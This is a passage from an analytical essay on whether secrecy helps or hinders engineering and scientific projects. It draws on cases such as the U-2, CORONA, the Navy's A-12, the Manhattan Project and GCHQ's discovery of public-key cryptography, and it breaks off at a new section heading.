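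The Air Force, an open institution, rejected Lockheed's design, but Land's group, a secret one, wanted it. Few members of Congress knew of the wider panel the group belonged to. The group learned of the design after the rejection, studied it at meetings that usually had fewer than ten people, and took it to Dulles and Eisenhower. The aircraft companies had thought the Air Force was the only possible buyer, so they had no reason to save their strangest ideas for someone else.

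The Air Force and Land's group differed in more than their secrecy. Many Air Force officers wanted a more conventional military aircraft. Land's group consisted of scientists who wanted photographs of the Soviet Union, and they might have preferred Lockheed's design even if they had met in public. They also had no need to hide their work from a superior who would have stopped it, because Eisenhower had asked for the wider panel and readily approved the aircraft once he heard about it. They didn't run much of a pilot either. They consulted experts and studied the design on paper, and the first real test came when the aircraft flew.

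The model, in which a researcher runs tests without her manager's knowledge, fits the building of the aircraft even less well. The president had approved the project by the time Johnson's team started, and Bissell followed it closely for the CIA. On the A-12, the customer insisted on radar tests before letting Lockheed go ahead.

Overholser's stealth software is the best example of a strange idea that needed an inexpensive trial. But he took it straight to Rich. He had no need to hide the work from Rich, who was willing to approve an odd idea.

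Joseph and Poznansky's argument fits the U-2 better if we treat Eisenhower and the CIA as the researcher and Congress as the manager. The argument allows this because it needs only one barrier somewhere in the hierarchy. Dulles hid the U-2 from nearly all of Congress. An open debate might have delayed or stopped the aircraft, but we don't know what Congress would have done.

The model is about which ideas an agency pursues, so even if it fit the U-2 perfectly, it would explain only why the government tried the plane at all. It includes no factor that would make an approved aircraft quicker or cheaper to build.

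### Curtains in a phone factory

An experiment in southern China provides better evidence that people can work faster when their superiors aren't watching. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied what was then the world's second-largest mobile phone factory. Its managers had designed it so that they could see everything. They had clear views across floors as long as football fields, and staff wore hats coloured by job.

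Bernstein first placed three students on the production lines as ordinary workers for a month. Only three senior managers at the factory knew who they were. The other workers taught the students faster ways to do their jobs, then taught them to go back to the official method whenever a manager appeared. One student estimated that an unofficial way of applying bar-code stickers was at least four times as fast as the approved one. The workers earned a flat rate per shift, however fast they worked. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and the workers hid their improvements because they expected to get into trouble or to have to justify the changes with data they didn't have.

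Bernstein had planned to make the lines even more visible for the main experiment, but a worker said they could get much more done with curtains all around the line, so he tried that instead. He put curtains around two of the 16 lines, chosen at random, for five months. Each line had a day crew and a night crew, so four crews worked behind curtains and 28 worked in view.

Output on the curtained lines rose from 216 working devices an hour to 240, while output on the other lines fell from 219 to 218. The curtained lines therefore gained about 25 devices an hour relative to the others, or nearly 12 percent. After Bernstein allowed for lasting differences between individual lines, the gain was about 15 to 17 devices an hour, or 7 to 8 percent.

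People sometimes work harder because they know someone is studying them. The night crews thought the curtains were for the day shift, yet night output behind the curtains rose even more, from 212 to 247. This makes it less likely that being studied explains the increase, but doesn't rule it out, because the crews swapped shifts roughly once a month.

Workers credited the improvement about equally to three changes. They could fix small problems as they arose, try new methods before explaining them, and stop wasting time on interruptions and on hiding what they did. They swapped jobs when someone fell behind and learned each other's tasks. On one line, a supervisor had English error messages translated so that workers could fix simple computer faults without waiting for an engineer. The students counted 16 new ideas that workers tried in the first week.

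This resembles Joseph and Poznansky's mechanism, because the workers could try something first and show afterwards that it worked. The factory's analysts took about a month to notice the higher output, and then plenty of people came behind the curtains to find out why. Like Johnson's tent, the curtains kept outsiders away while letting the people inside share ideas freely, and the curtained lines became the loudest in the factory.

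But nobody needed a clearance or a cover story to work behind the curtain, and managers could walk in whenever they liked. If the Skunk Works benefited from the same effect, it could have gotten much of the benefit by keeping inspectors and visitors away, without making the aircraft secret.

The phone workers hid better methods because getting them approved was slow and difficult. Under Johnson, Skunk Works mechanics had no more privacy than the phone workers, but they had more freedom. They could get a drawing changed within hours, so they had much less reason to hide anything.

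The experiment covered one factory, where workers assembled a product someone else had designed. Bernstein also never got to remove the curtains to see whether output would fall again, because the busy season came and then the product lines changed.

The factory's managers could safely leave the workers alone because computers kept counting how many working devices each line produced. Johnson had no such count for the A-12. A badly installed wire might not fail until the aircraft was flying at Mach 3, and in 1965 he responded to such faults by watching his electrical workers much more closely.

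## How did other secret engineering projects fare?

The U-2, Lockheed's A-12 and the F-117 all went into service, so they alone are poor evidence of how often secret projects succeed.

### Counting the failures

Suppose a government starts 40 secret projects and 10 of them work, a success rate of 25 percent. The public eventually learns about nine of the 10 successes through museums and memoirs, but about only three of the 30 failures, because most records of failures stay secret. Anyone who counts the known projects will find nine successes out of 12, or 75 percent.

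Suppose the same government also starts 40 projects in the open, where everyone can see what happens, and 16 of them work. The open projects succeed more often, at 40 percent against 25 percent for the secret ones. But judging only by the projects people have heard of, the secret ones seem to succeed more often, at 75 percent against 40.

If people heard about 90 percent of secret successes but only 10 percent of secret failures, a true success rate of one in four would look like three in four. Nobody knows how much more likely people are to hear about successes than failures among secret American defence projects, so we can't work backwards to correct for this selection effect.

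Some of the failures did become public. The first example is a project that looked like a failure for a year and a half but was a success.

### CORONA's twelve failures

CORONA was the first American reconnaissance satellite. It photographed the Soviet Union on film and dropped the film to Earth in a capsule, which an aircraft caught in midair as it parachuted down.

The idea for the satellite began in the Air Force. According to Joseph and Poznansky, the Air Force Secretary, Donald Quarles, ruled that nobody could build even a mock-up without his approval, and he wouldn't pay for serious development. Nobody had yet put a satellite into orbit, and the government was trying to cut spending. Members of the satellite team then devised a plan called Second Story, in which the Air Force would announce that it had cancelled the satellite and the CIA would restart it in secret.

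The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, before the plan went ahead, and American officials became much keener on satellites. Eisenhower moved the project to the CIA and put Bissell, who had run the U-2, in charge. Secrecy gave CORONA a way around Quarles, but after Sputnik an open programme might have won approval too.

Corona's early launches went badly. *Corona Comes in From the Cold*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the problems began in January 1959, when small rockets on the upper stage fired too early. In April a capsule came down on the wrong side of the planet. Two flights in June failed to reach the right orbit, two more missions failed in August, and managers grounded the programme for tests. *CORONA*, a history by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, lists 12 failed missions and then a 13th that worked but carried no film.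 The next flight, launched on August 18, 1960, was the first full success, and a cargo plane caught its capsule the following day.

The count depends a little on what qualifies as a failure. The magazine says that the flight of February 28, 1959, reached orbit and that the team considered it a success, though it carried no camera or capsule. *Lockheed WS-117L*, a reference page on the satellites, says the flight never reached orbit.

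CORONA survived even though the public could follow many of its failures. The government announced the launches under the name Discoverer and kept the camera secret. Eisenhower and Dulles, who could have stopped the project, knew about both the camera and the failures. They were asking questions by the summer of 1959, but they also badly needed the photographs, especially after the Soviets shot down Powers's U-2 in May 1960.

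Secrecy may have helped CORONA by limiting Congress's involvement. Like the U-2, the project could draw on the CIA director's unvouchered funds, which Joseph and Poznansky think almost certainly helped prevent interference. But their evidence is about how the project won approval, and they don't describe anyone trying to cancel it after the failures began. The cover story could also have made the failures harder to defend, since officials couldn't say why the satellite mattered. Open projects can survive repeated failures too. NASA's first six Ranger moon probes failed publicly before the seventh succeeded in 1964.

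### Suntan, the hydrogen aircraft

Early in 1956, with the U-2 nearly ready, Kelly Johnson offered the Air Force a faster successor that would burn liquid hydrogen. *Liquid Hydrogen as a Propulsion Fuel, 1945-1959* (Sloop, 1978), a NASA history, devotes a chapter to the project, code-named *Suntan*. Johnson promised to fly the first of two prototypes within 18 months. The plane would cruise at Mach 2.5 at about 99,000 feet. The Air Force, which had missed its chance to buy the U-2, accepted quickly.

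Suntan was run much like the U-2. Only about 25 people had full access, and officials waived the normal purchasing procedures, which saved months. Johnson's assistant Ben Rich visited university and government laboratories to learn about hydrogen, and one of the country's leading experts on it became a consultant.

The secrecy caused some strange problems. Liquid hydrogen is so light that the trailers carrying it needed only one axle, but officials at weighing stations had never seen such a big single-axle trailer and kept asking what was inside. So the Air Force ordered a new model with a second axle it didn't need. At about two o'clock one morning, an oven caught fire at the Skunk Works' hydrogen test site, less than a kilometre from the Burbank runways. More than 500 gallons of liquid hydrogen were stored nearby, and for security reasons nobody could call the fire department. Rich decided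 to dump the hydrogen on the ground. Luckily, it didn't ignite, but it filled the site with fog about five feet deep, up to the necks of some two dozen people.

The aircraft failed because its range was too short. The Air Force wanted it to reach targets at least 1,740 miles away and return, but Johnson concluded during the first six months that it could manage only about 1,240. When the Air Force Secretary asked Johnson in 1957 how much he could improve on that, he said practically not at all. Extra fuel would add about 3 percent, and Pratt & Whitney expected to cut the engine's fuel consumption by no more than 6 percent over five years. Together, these improvements would have raised the figure to only about 1,350 miles.

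That September the Air Force released $32.3 million of the $95 million it had budgeted for the year. Work on the aircraft stopped soon after, though engine tests continued into 1958. In February 1959 the Air Force officers managing Suntan, tired of waiting for a decision, asked their superiors to end it.

People who had worked on Suntan later disagreed about why it ended and how much it cost. Johnson blamed the range and the difficulty of supplying hydrogen around the world. The project manager, Norman Appold, pointed to the political risk of flying over Soviet territory, and another officer said the Air Force needed the money elsewhere. Several put the cost at about $100 million, but Appold was sure it was closer to $250 million. Nobody knows the true figure because the Air Force had hidden the spending in so many places. Even $100 million is more than five times what the CIA paid Lockheed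 for its U-2s.

Johnson told the Air Force the bad news himself, so secrecy didn't keep it from them. The Air Force doubted him and paid three other companies for studies, and Boeing produced a larger design with about twice the range of Johnson's. Johnson was probably right about his own aircraft, but a wider group of designers found a better one.

Suntan is also hard to call a simple failure. Its technology led directly to the first hydrogen rocket engine to fly. Its largest hydrogen plant, which cost $27 million, opened too late for the aircraft but supplied the space programme.

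### The D-21 drone

The D-21 was Lockheed's attempt to photograph defended territory at Mach 3 without risking a pilot. It was supposed to fly over its target and then drop a hatch containing the camera, which an aircraft or ship would recover.

Lockheed first launched the D-21 drone from the back of a modified A-12. On July 30, 1966, a D-21 hit its carrier aircraft as it separated, destroying both. The two crewmen ejected, but one drowned when his pressure suit leaked, according to Roadrunners Internationale's *Project Tagboard*. After that, the programme switched to launching the drones from B-52 bombers, with a rocket to bring them up to speed.

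The D-21 drone flew four missions over China between November 1969 and March 1971. The National Reconnaissance Office's *TAGBOARD Missions* (1970), a memo for senior officials, says the first reached 84,000 feet and Mach 3.27. But only two of the four drones completed their flights, and *Lockheed D-21 Tagboard*, a reference page, reports that nobody recovered either camera. The programme ended in July 1971, partly because of these results. By then CORONA satellites had been sending back film for more than ten years.

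Two launch aircraft and 20 drones cost about $440 million in 2019 prices. The total was higher, since Lockheed built 38 drones. The missions over China produced no photographs.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that secrecy caused the failures, and an open project could have lost its cameras just as easily. Albert Wheelon, the CIA's head of science and technology, also had access to the project and questioned the whole idea. In a 1966 memo quoted in UAS Vision's *The Blackbird Had a Drone Sidekick*, he asked what would happen politically if a drone came down in the Soviet Union, China or Cuba.

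Secrecy did affect the Skunk Works' reputation. The government released scores of records on the D-21 drone only in March 2019, according to The National Interest's *The Mach 3 D-21 Drone Was a Secret America Cold War Spy* (2019). The public had known about the SR-71 since 1964.

### The Navy's A-12

The Navy's A-12 Avenger II, unrelated to Lockheed's A-12, was a stealthy bomber for aircraft carriers. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas worked on it together, and it was a special access program from the beginning.

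In January 1988 the companies signed a contract to develop the Avenger II, with a ceiling of $4.78 billion and a first flight due in June 1990. On April 26, 1990, after a review of major aircraft programmes, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the Avenger II was in good shape. On May 31 the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the companies admitted that the plane would fly late, miss some of its specifications and cost more than they could absorb.

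By the following January the design was 8,000 pounds overweight and 18 months late. Cheney asked how much more the program would cost, and nobody could tell him. The Navy cancelled the contract on January 7, 1991, before any Avenger II had flown. Congress's audit office put the spending on the program at almost $2.7 billion (GAO 1991).

Official inquiries looked closely at who had known about the trouble. One Pentagon office, under the analyst Gary Christle, specialised in spotting overruns by comparing contractors' cost reports with those from earlier programmes. Abba (2026), who worked in the office, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that it could not do its routine checks on the Avenger II because the programme was so highly classified.

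Christle finally got access on March 26, 1990. Within a day or two he concluded that development would cost at least $1 billion more than the ceiling. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) records his view that the problems in the data were easy for anyone to see. Every quarter, the Navy had been sending the cost reports to the Defense Secretary's office, where staff kept them under special access rules. So for more than two years, the people best able to interpret the figures weren't allowed to read reports held by their own department. Abba admired Christle and later testified for the government against the contractors, but the Inspector General's review supports Abba's account on this point.

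Access limits can't be the whole explanation, because people with access had already warned of problems. In July 1989 a Navy cost analyst calculated that the contract could exceed its ceiling by $200 million, but the programme manager gave his superiors a lower estimate. That October, the Pentagon comptroller's staff predicted a one-year delay and a $500 million overrun. They withdrew the warning after the Navy Secretary and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, disagreed with it.

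Christle's figures reached Cheney at briefings on March 28 and April 5, but Betti didn't present them as a serious problem. He preferred the assurances from the Navy and the companies. In May, after the companies privately admitted they would probably exceed the ceiling, an admiral kept the news from the Navy's acquisition chief. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991), he didn't want to bring his boss a problem without a solution. The Navy's own inquiry concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the trouble if people had used them properly.

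Secrecy also made the warning easier to ignore. Betti told investigators that he had seen Christle as a "new kid on the block" on the Avenger II, but Christle was new only because the security rules had kept him out. If Christle had followed the programme since 1988, Betti would have needed another reason to discount his estimate.

The rules also gave the contractors some power over their inspectors. When Pentagon cost analysts visited General Dynamics in January 1990, they had to hand over their notes for a security review. The company lost one set, then decided that those notes had contained nothing classified. The Inspector General objected to any procedure that lets a contractor control its overseers' notes.

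There were barriers within the project too. A Pentagon analyst told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the two companies held back useful technology from each other because they were rivals for an Air Force fighter. The companies accused the Navy of withholding knowledge they needed to do the job. More than a billion dollars depended on that claim, so it deserves some suspicion, but nobody has been able to test it. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that judges couldn't decide the matter without exposing military secrets, and the two sides settled in 2014.

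The Avenger II would have been in trouble even without any of this. The companies had too little experience with the composite materials it needed. They also allowed nine months to get from design to assembly, when 14 was normal, and accepted a fixed price for work nobody had done before. Lockheed's A-12 also went badly over budget, but Bissell knew early enough to complain to Johnson and send an engineer to watch the work. Cheney didn't learn of the Avenger II's overruns until after he had vouched for the aircraft to Congress.

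### MKULTRA

Betti at least received a warning, whereas Allen Dulles set up MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a method of mind control, so that he would hear very little about it. In 1953 he gave a chemist, Sidney Gottlieb, $300,000 exempt from financial controls and let him run experiments as he wished.

Joseph and Poznansky describe how Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without telling them. In San Francisco, sex workers lured strangers to a CIA safe house, where staff drugged them and watched. Frank Olson, a civilian Army employee, fell to his death from a hotel window after the team secretly dosed him. CIA investigators said the team had failed to take normal precautions. Dulles sent Gottlieb a critical letter, but nobody examined the rest of the programme, and the experiments continued.

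Outside review would very likely have stopped these experiments on ethical grounds. It might also have shown that they were bad science, since drugging strangers in an apartment is a poor way to learn what a drug does. Gottlieb took nearly a decade to conclude that the effects were too unpredictable to be useful. He later destroyed the files on the orders of Richard Helms, by then CIA director, so other scientists can't check most of his work.

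Aircraft designers have a safeguard that Gottlieb lacked, because even a secret aircraft has to fly. Johnson couldn't have spent ten years believing in a design that didn't work.

### Why there is no success rate

CORONA succeeded, while Suntan, the D-21 and the Avenger II produced no working aircraft and no useful photographs. These four projects are known because they were important, expensive or scandalous. They aren't a random sample, so their success rate of one in four may not hold for secret projects in general.

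To calculate a success rate, researchers would need the original budget and schedule of every special access program begun in a given period, including cancelled ones, but the government keeps even the existence of some programs secret. They would also have to compare these programs with open projects of similar difficulty, which is hard because officials tend to reserve the heaviest secrecy for unusually ambitious technology. If secret projects overran more often, it might be because they were harder.

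Public audits cover only part of the record on secret engineering projects. GAO (2026) reports that the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes have wasted billions of dollars since 1990, often without delivering anything usable. The Army's augmented-reality headgear, for example, is still not in service after three attempts. The Army developed it in public, so openness does not guarantee success.

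GAO's *Controls Over Classified Documents for a Special Access Program at Lockheed Corporation* (1986) compares secret and ordinary work at one company, but on document handling rather than cost or speed. Lockheed managed classified documents well in its regular programmes but poorly in the special access one, where it couldn't account for some of them despite stricter rules.

Auditors have also had trouble covering other secret work. In 2017 the Department of Defense Inspector General recommended that the Pentagon's contract auditors include special access contracts in their annual plans. DefenseScoop's *Policy hurdles, disconnect with Pentagon office lead to mixed success* (2026) covers a GAO report on U.S. Special Operations Command, whose programmes have had mixed success in meeting cost and schedule goals. GAO partly blamed disagreement over how much information the command's Pentagon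 overseers should get.

The B-21 stealth bomber is a modern case, but outsiders can't properly compare its progress with the original plan because the Air Force has kept many details of the programme classified. Northrop Grumman won the contract in 2015, first flew the aircraft in November 2023, and two months later announced a loss of nearly $1.6 billion on early production.

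## What happened when secret groups did science?

Kelly Johnson knew what each aircraft had to do before he designed it. Scientists often start without knowing what they will find, so nobody can say in advance who will need which information. A secret group doing science has to make a discovery, catch its own mistakes and get the result to people who can use it. It may do one of these well and another badly, so each should be judged separately.

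### Groves and Szilard

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. More than 600,000 people worked on it over the years, according to Borpujari (2021), and its managers kept most of them from knowing what it was for. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted on compartmentalization, according to the Nuclear Museum.

In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, Groves argued that this not only prevented leaks but also made people more efficient, because they had to "stick to their knitting." In his view, the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy scientists' curiosity. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, points out that the scientists' work was only one of many things Groves had to bring together. Groves's argument is strong for much of the other work, since a construction crew can build a factory without knowing any nuclear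 physics.

Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, thought compartmentalization was delaying the bomb. He said so often enough that Groves considered him troublesome at best and an enemy agent at worst, according to *Leo Szilard*, a profile from the US Energy Department's scientific information office (OSTI).

One of his examples appears in a memo, Szilard (1944). On March 30, 1944, the laboratory's head, Arthur Compton, asked him whether a liquid alloy of lead and bismuth could serve as a coolant in contact with beryllium. Szilard replied that in mid-November he had asked a colleague, Chipman, to investigate this, but Chipman had orders to concentrate on water cooling and could spare nobody. By the time Compton asked, four and a half months later, the question had become important and nobody knew the answer.

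This is weaker evidence against compartments than Szilard supposed, because Chipman had heard and understood the question but had been told to do something else. Any project with a deadline drops some questions, and the water-cooled reactors did produce the plutonium.

Szilard supported keeping secrets from Germany, and before the United States entered the war he urged other physicists to stop publishing their work on nuclear fission. Many did. *Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004) says that as a result German scientists spent the war trying to slow neutrons with heavy water instead of graphite, which was far more useful. The German physicist Walther Bothe had tested graphite and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because of impurities. The Americans knew that pure graphite worked. A published measurement could have shown the Germans their mistake, although the expense of purifying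 graphite also discouraged them. Szilard wanted secrecy to keep the Germans from learning what the Americans knew, but secrecy between groups within a project can also keep colleagues from correcting each other's mistakes.

### Los Alamos and Oak Ridge

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb. He persuaded Groves to let the scientific staff discuss their work among themselves, including at a regular colloquium, while fences and mail censors kept the work from outsiders. Dyson writes in *Secrecy versus Openness* that when Oppenheimer introduced formal secrecy rules in November 1943, he promised to keep their interference with the work to a minimum.

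Richard Feynman was a very junior physicist when he arrived at Los Alamos. In *Los Alamos From Below*, he recalls that Hans Bethe, a senior theorist who needed someone to argue with, came to his office to try out ideas. He also says that Niels Bohr, the most famous physicist there, asked to see him before meeting the senior staff because Feynman was the only one who would tell Bohr when an idea was bad.

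Before Los Alamos opened, Feynman's boss sent him to the Chicago laboratory to learn about each group's problems. One group had spent three months on a calculation. Feynman suggested another method, and they solved it in half an hour. A security officer deciding who needed to know about that calculation would have had no reason to choose him.

The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated the uranium for the bomb, were much more closed. The Army didn't want knowledge from Los Alamos to leave Los Alamos. But the Oak Ridge staff kept getting their uranium measurements wrong, and the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why. He noticed workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

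The Army had calculated that the plant would never hold enough purified uranium to make a bomb. Its planners didn't know that water slows neutrons and makes them much more effective at splitting uranium, which was basic knowledge at Los Alamos. In water, a hundredth of the amount could start a reaction that would kill people nearby with radiation.

Feynman inspected the Oak Ridge plant and found that the danger was worse than Segrè had thought, because workers had stored large lots of boxes on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that they couldn't follow the rules unless they understood them. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. The plant's engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

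As with the chlorinated water that ruined the A-12's wing panels, the facts needed to spot the danger were in different places. Compartmentalization had kept the discovery of how neutrons behave in water from the people whose lives depended on it, though it had not prevented the discovery itself. A visitor's chance observation exposed the problem.

Free discussion at Los Alamos also carried a security risk, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Edward Teller, another Los Alamos physicist, later guessed in an article for the Hoover Institution that Fuchs had sped up Soviet research by three to 20 years. Stricter limits on sharing information might have reduced the damage, but Fuchs worked on the theory of the bomb and would have needed to know a great deal under any rules.

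### The computing group

The laboratory used IBM business machines, which added, multiplied and sorted numbers on punched cards, to calculate how much energy the bomb would release. Most of the operators were young soldiers the Army had chosen for their engineering ability. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they completed three problems in nine months.

Feynman then took over the group. Oppenheimer got permission from the security staff for Feynman to explain the work, and the soldiers learned that they were helping to build a weapon and that a higher pressure in the results meant a bigger explosion. Feynman recalled a "complete transformation." The soldiers started working at night without supervision and inventing better methods. They completed nine problems in the next three months, compared with one every three months before.

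Other things changed besides secrecy. Feynman replaced the previous leader, Stanley Frankel, who had become so fascinated by the machines that he was making one print tables of arctangents while the real work slowed down. The operators also had more practice by then, and they began to run two or three problems at once, using cards of different colours, so that one deck could go through a machine while another was elsewhere in the cycle. Another history from OSTI credits Feynman with this system.

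If running three decks at once tripled the output, we would still have to divide the remaining threefold increase among the new boss, the extra practice and the lecture. The lecture may also have helped produce some of the new methods, so the causes can't be separated neatly.

The figures are approximate as well. Feynman gave them from memory some 30 years later, and in the same talk he quoted a colleague who put the group's output at nearly two problems a month, not three. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the time for each calculation fell from three months to less than three weeks, a little more than a fourfold improvement. The group clearly got much faster, but nobody can say how much of the gain came from telling its members what they were doing.

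The best evidence that understanding helped is a trick that the soldiers running the machines devised near the end of the war. Each problem used a deck of about 50 cards, and a wrong number on one card affected only its neighbours in the next cycle, then their neighbours in the cycle after that. The soldiers had previously gone back and repeated the work when they found a mistake. With the new method, they took about ten cards around the mistake and ran this small deck quickly through the machines while the full deck continued. When the small deck caught up, they used it to replace the faulty cards.

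A worker can see when a U-2 bolt doesn't fit, but even an absurd number on a punched card looks much like a sensible one to someone who doesn't know that it stands for a pressure.

Still, the Manhattan Project is an imperfect test of secret science. Scientists had discovered fission and published their findings before the project began, and Feynman described the work at Los Alamos as "mostly engineering." A later British discovery is closer to pure research.

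### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ is the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect British ones. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering keys safely to thousands of users was expensive. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, wondered whether the shared key was necessary. An old report from Bell Telephone Laboratories had given him a clue. It described a phone system in which the person receiving a call added noise to the line, then subtracted it to hear the message. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and the caller would need no secret.

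In January 1970 Ellis wrote an internal paper showing that something similar was possible in principle for written messages. The recipient would give everyone a way to lock a message but keep the only means of unlocking it. To make this practical, Ellis needed a calculation that anyone could do but only the recipient could reverse, and nobody at GCHQ found one for more than three years.

Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician, joined the agency in September 1973. A colleague described Ellis's idea to him, and Cocks worked out a solution in his head that evening. The solution depends on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product.

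The method works with small numbers too. The recipient secretly chooses the primes 3 and 11 and announces their product, 33. To send the number 4, you raise it to the power of 33, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31. To decode it, the recipient subtracts 1 from each prime, giving 2 and 10, whose lowest common multiple is 10. He then finds a number, 7, that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 33 and divided by 10. He raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone can work out that 33 is 3 times 11, but an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer has no known practical way to find the primes when they are hundreds of digits long.

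Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, was sceptical of Cocks's work and looked for a flaw in it. He found a different way for two people to agree on a key in public, and by 1976 he had a simple version. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 2 and 11. One person secretly chooses 3, calculates 2³ and announces 8. The other secretly chooses 4, calculates 2⁴ and announces 5, the remainder after dividing 16 by 11. The first person then calculates 5³ and the second 8⁴. When they divide by 11, both get a remainder of 4, which becomes their shared key. With very large numbers, an eavesdropper who has seen both announced numbers can't feasibly work out the key.

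Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing about this work, published the general idea and Williamson's method in 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks, now called RSA after their initials. GCHQ did not reveal its discoveries until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

Secrecy from outsiders didn't prevent a major mathematical discovery or make GCHQ slower than the rest of the world. But Cocks could contribute only because a colleague was free to tell him about the problem. The blog SIGINT Historian (2022) says that after the war GCHQ had far fewer internal compartments than its predecessor at Bletchley Park and avoided artificial barriers to sharing knowledge. Under a strict need-to-know rule, a new employee working on something else might never have heard of Ellis's idea.

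Outside GCHQ, Diffie and Hellman saw that the idea could also provide digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Ellis, Cocks and Williamson's released papers from the 1970s don't include these. Publication also let any interested mathematician look for the missing calculation, and the MIT group found one within months, whereas GCHQ had taken more than three years. That is only one comparison, and GCHQ might have been quicker if it had hired Cocks sooner.

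Outsiders could also test the published method. In 1977 the MIT group challenged readers of *Scientific American* to break a message that depended on a 129-digit number. Hundreds of volunteers broke it in 1994, using computers connected by the internet. Such attempts helped users judge how large their numbers had to be. GCHQ had good mathematicians to check Cocks's work, but it couldn't ask outsiders to attack it.

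As far as outsiders know, GCHQ made no practical use of the method in the 1970s, partly because of secrecy, but also because computers were too slow and the government already had couriers to deliver keys. Even in the open, people made little use of public-key cryptography until the 1990s, when it let them send credit card numbers to shops they had never dealt with. But the future users with the most to gain were strangers trading over a public network, and they couldn't ask GCHQ for the method because they didn't know GCHQ had it.

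The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz used cryptography to argue for openness several years before GCHQ's announcement. Kantrowitz (1989) noted that Bobby Inman, a former head of the US National Security Agency, had objected to a few outside mathematicians publishing research on codes because foreign governments might learn from it. Kantrowitz inferred that the agency expected foreign secret services to miss things that open researchers would find, and asked why American secret researchers should do any better. GCHQ's early lead weakens this argument. But Kantrowitz also said that open research warns a country about weaknesses in its own codes, and the long public effort to break RSA supports this second point.

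### What the 1970 task force recommended

In July 1970, six months after Ellis wrote his paper, a task force of American defence scientists told the Pentagon that it was keeping far too much research secret. The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Defense Secretary, had set up the task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz. Its nine members included Teller.

The task force concluded that the Pentagon could perhaps classify as much as 90 percent less scientific and technical information. It recommended that research and most early development be open. Secrecy was most useful later, for detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques. Even then, officials should not count on keeping vital information from an enemy for more than a year.

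The task force was especially critical of special access rules, which it thought were more likely than not to "seriously impede difficult technical programs" because they kept out too many people who might contribute ideas. It examined one programme under these rules, a laser project called Eighth Card, and decided that the Pentagon should never have imposed them. It accepted that such rules might have worked during the Second World War, when most of the best scientists were already doing secret research full time. By 1970 many good scientists were at most part-time advisers to the military, and secret laboratories were struggling to recruit. One member predicted that if this went on for another decade, American weapons research would be little better than mediocre.

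The Skunk Works record is consistent with this advice. Most of Johnson's work was at the stage of drawings and manufacturing, where the task force thought secrecy was worthwhile. A few years later, the development of stealth roughly followed the stages the task force had recommended, since the theory was public and the heaviest restrictions came after Overholser's program had worked.

However, the task force's advice was expert judgement, and it had little time or staff to collect measurements. It may also have gone too far in saying that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret. GCHQ soon kept one secret for more than 25 years, although other people made the same discovery within seven years.

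### Bombs and computers

The task force supported its case by comparing fields. The United States and the Soviet Union both worked hard to keep the hydrogen bomb secret, but Britain and China soon had it too. The task force mainly contrasted this with the 1946 release of wartime research on computing and microwave electronics, which Quist also cites. It also doubted that transistors would have developed so well if the research had been secret.

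Teller made this argument for years. In *The Secrecy Charade*, a 1982 article in Reason, he wrote that the Soviets were probably ahead in the military fields that the United States kept secret, while the Americans led in high-technology industries. He thought trying to hide American progress in those industries would only slow it down. Dyson thinks he was right about digital computing.

The hydrogen bomb is good evidence that secrecy can't protect a lead forever. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had their breakthrough in 1951, and *The spark of the Super* (Chadwick, 2026) reports that Soviet and British scientists soon made comparable progress independently. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, less than three years after its first atomic bomb. But France, which the task force didn't mention, took more than eight years, so secrecy may have delayed some countries much more than others.

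The comparison with computing is much weaker evidence on the separate question of whether secrecy slowed American weapons research. Computer companies competed for thousands of customers who would pay for faster or cheaper machines, while nuclear weapons designers had one customer, the government. A government may also be satisfied with a bomb that is good enough, whereas people have kept finding uses for more computing power. Computing would probably have advanced faster than bomb design even under identical secrecy rules.

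The Soviet side of the comparison is harder for Teller to explain. Soviet weapons research was at least as secret as American research, so if the Soviets were ahead, secrecy can't have crippled them. Teller could reply that they had American secrets to work from as well as their own. That might explain how they caught up, but not how they got ahead. Their weakness in computing has explanations besides secrecy, including central planning and the lack of a commercial market. Soviet planners decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's machines, and this gives Teller some support, because the Soviets could study an American product and still be years behind if the Americans had moved on by the time they copied it.

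Computing wasn't completely open either. Bell Laboratories kept the transistor quiet for about six months after inventing it in December 1947, then licensed it widely, and chip makers have always guarded their manufacturing methods. Teller recognised this, and thought companies could protect complicated know-how for years, although a secret that fits into a few sentences wouldn't last long. His position was therefore closer to publishing the principles and keeping the methods secret than to complete openness.

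A fairer test would compare one field before and after a change in secrecy rules. The task force reported that research on civilian nuclear reactors accelerated remarkably after the government declassified the subject in the mid-1950s. But a 1954 law also allowed private companies to own reactors, so we can't tell how much of the acceleration came from openness.

### Mistakes that powerful people want to keep

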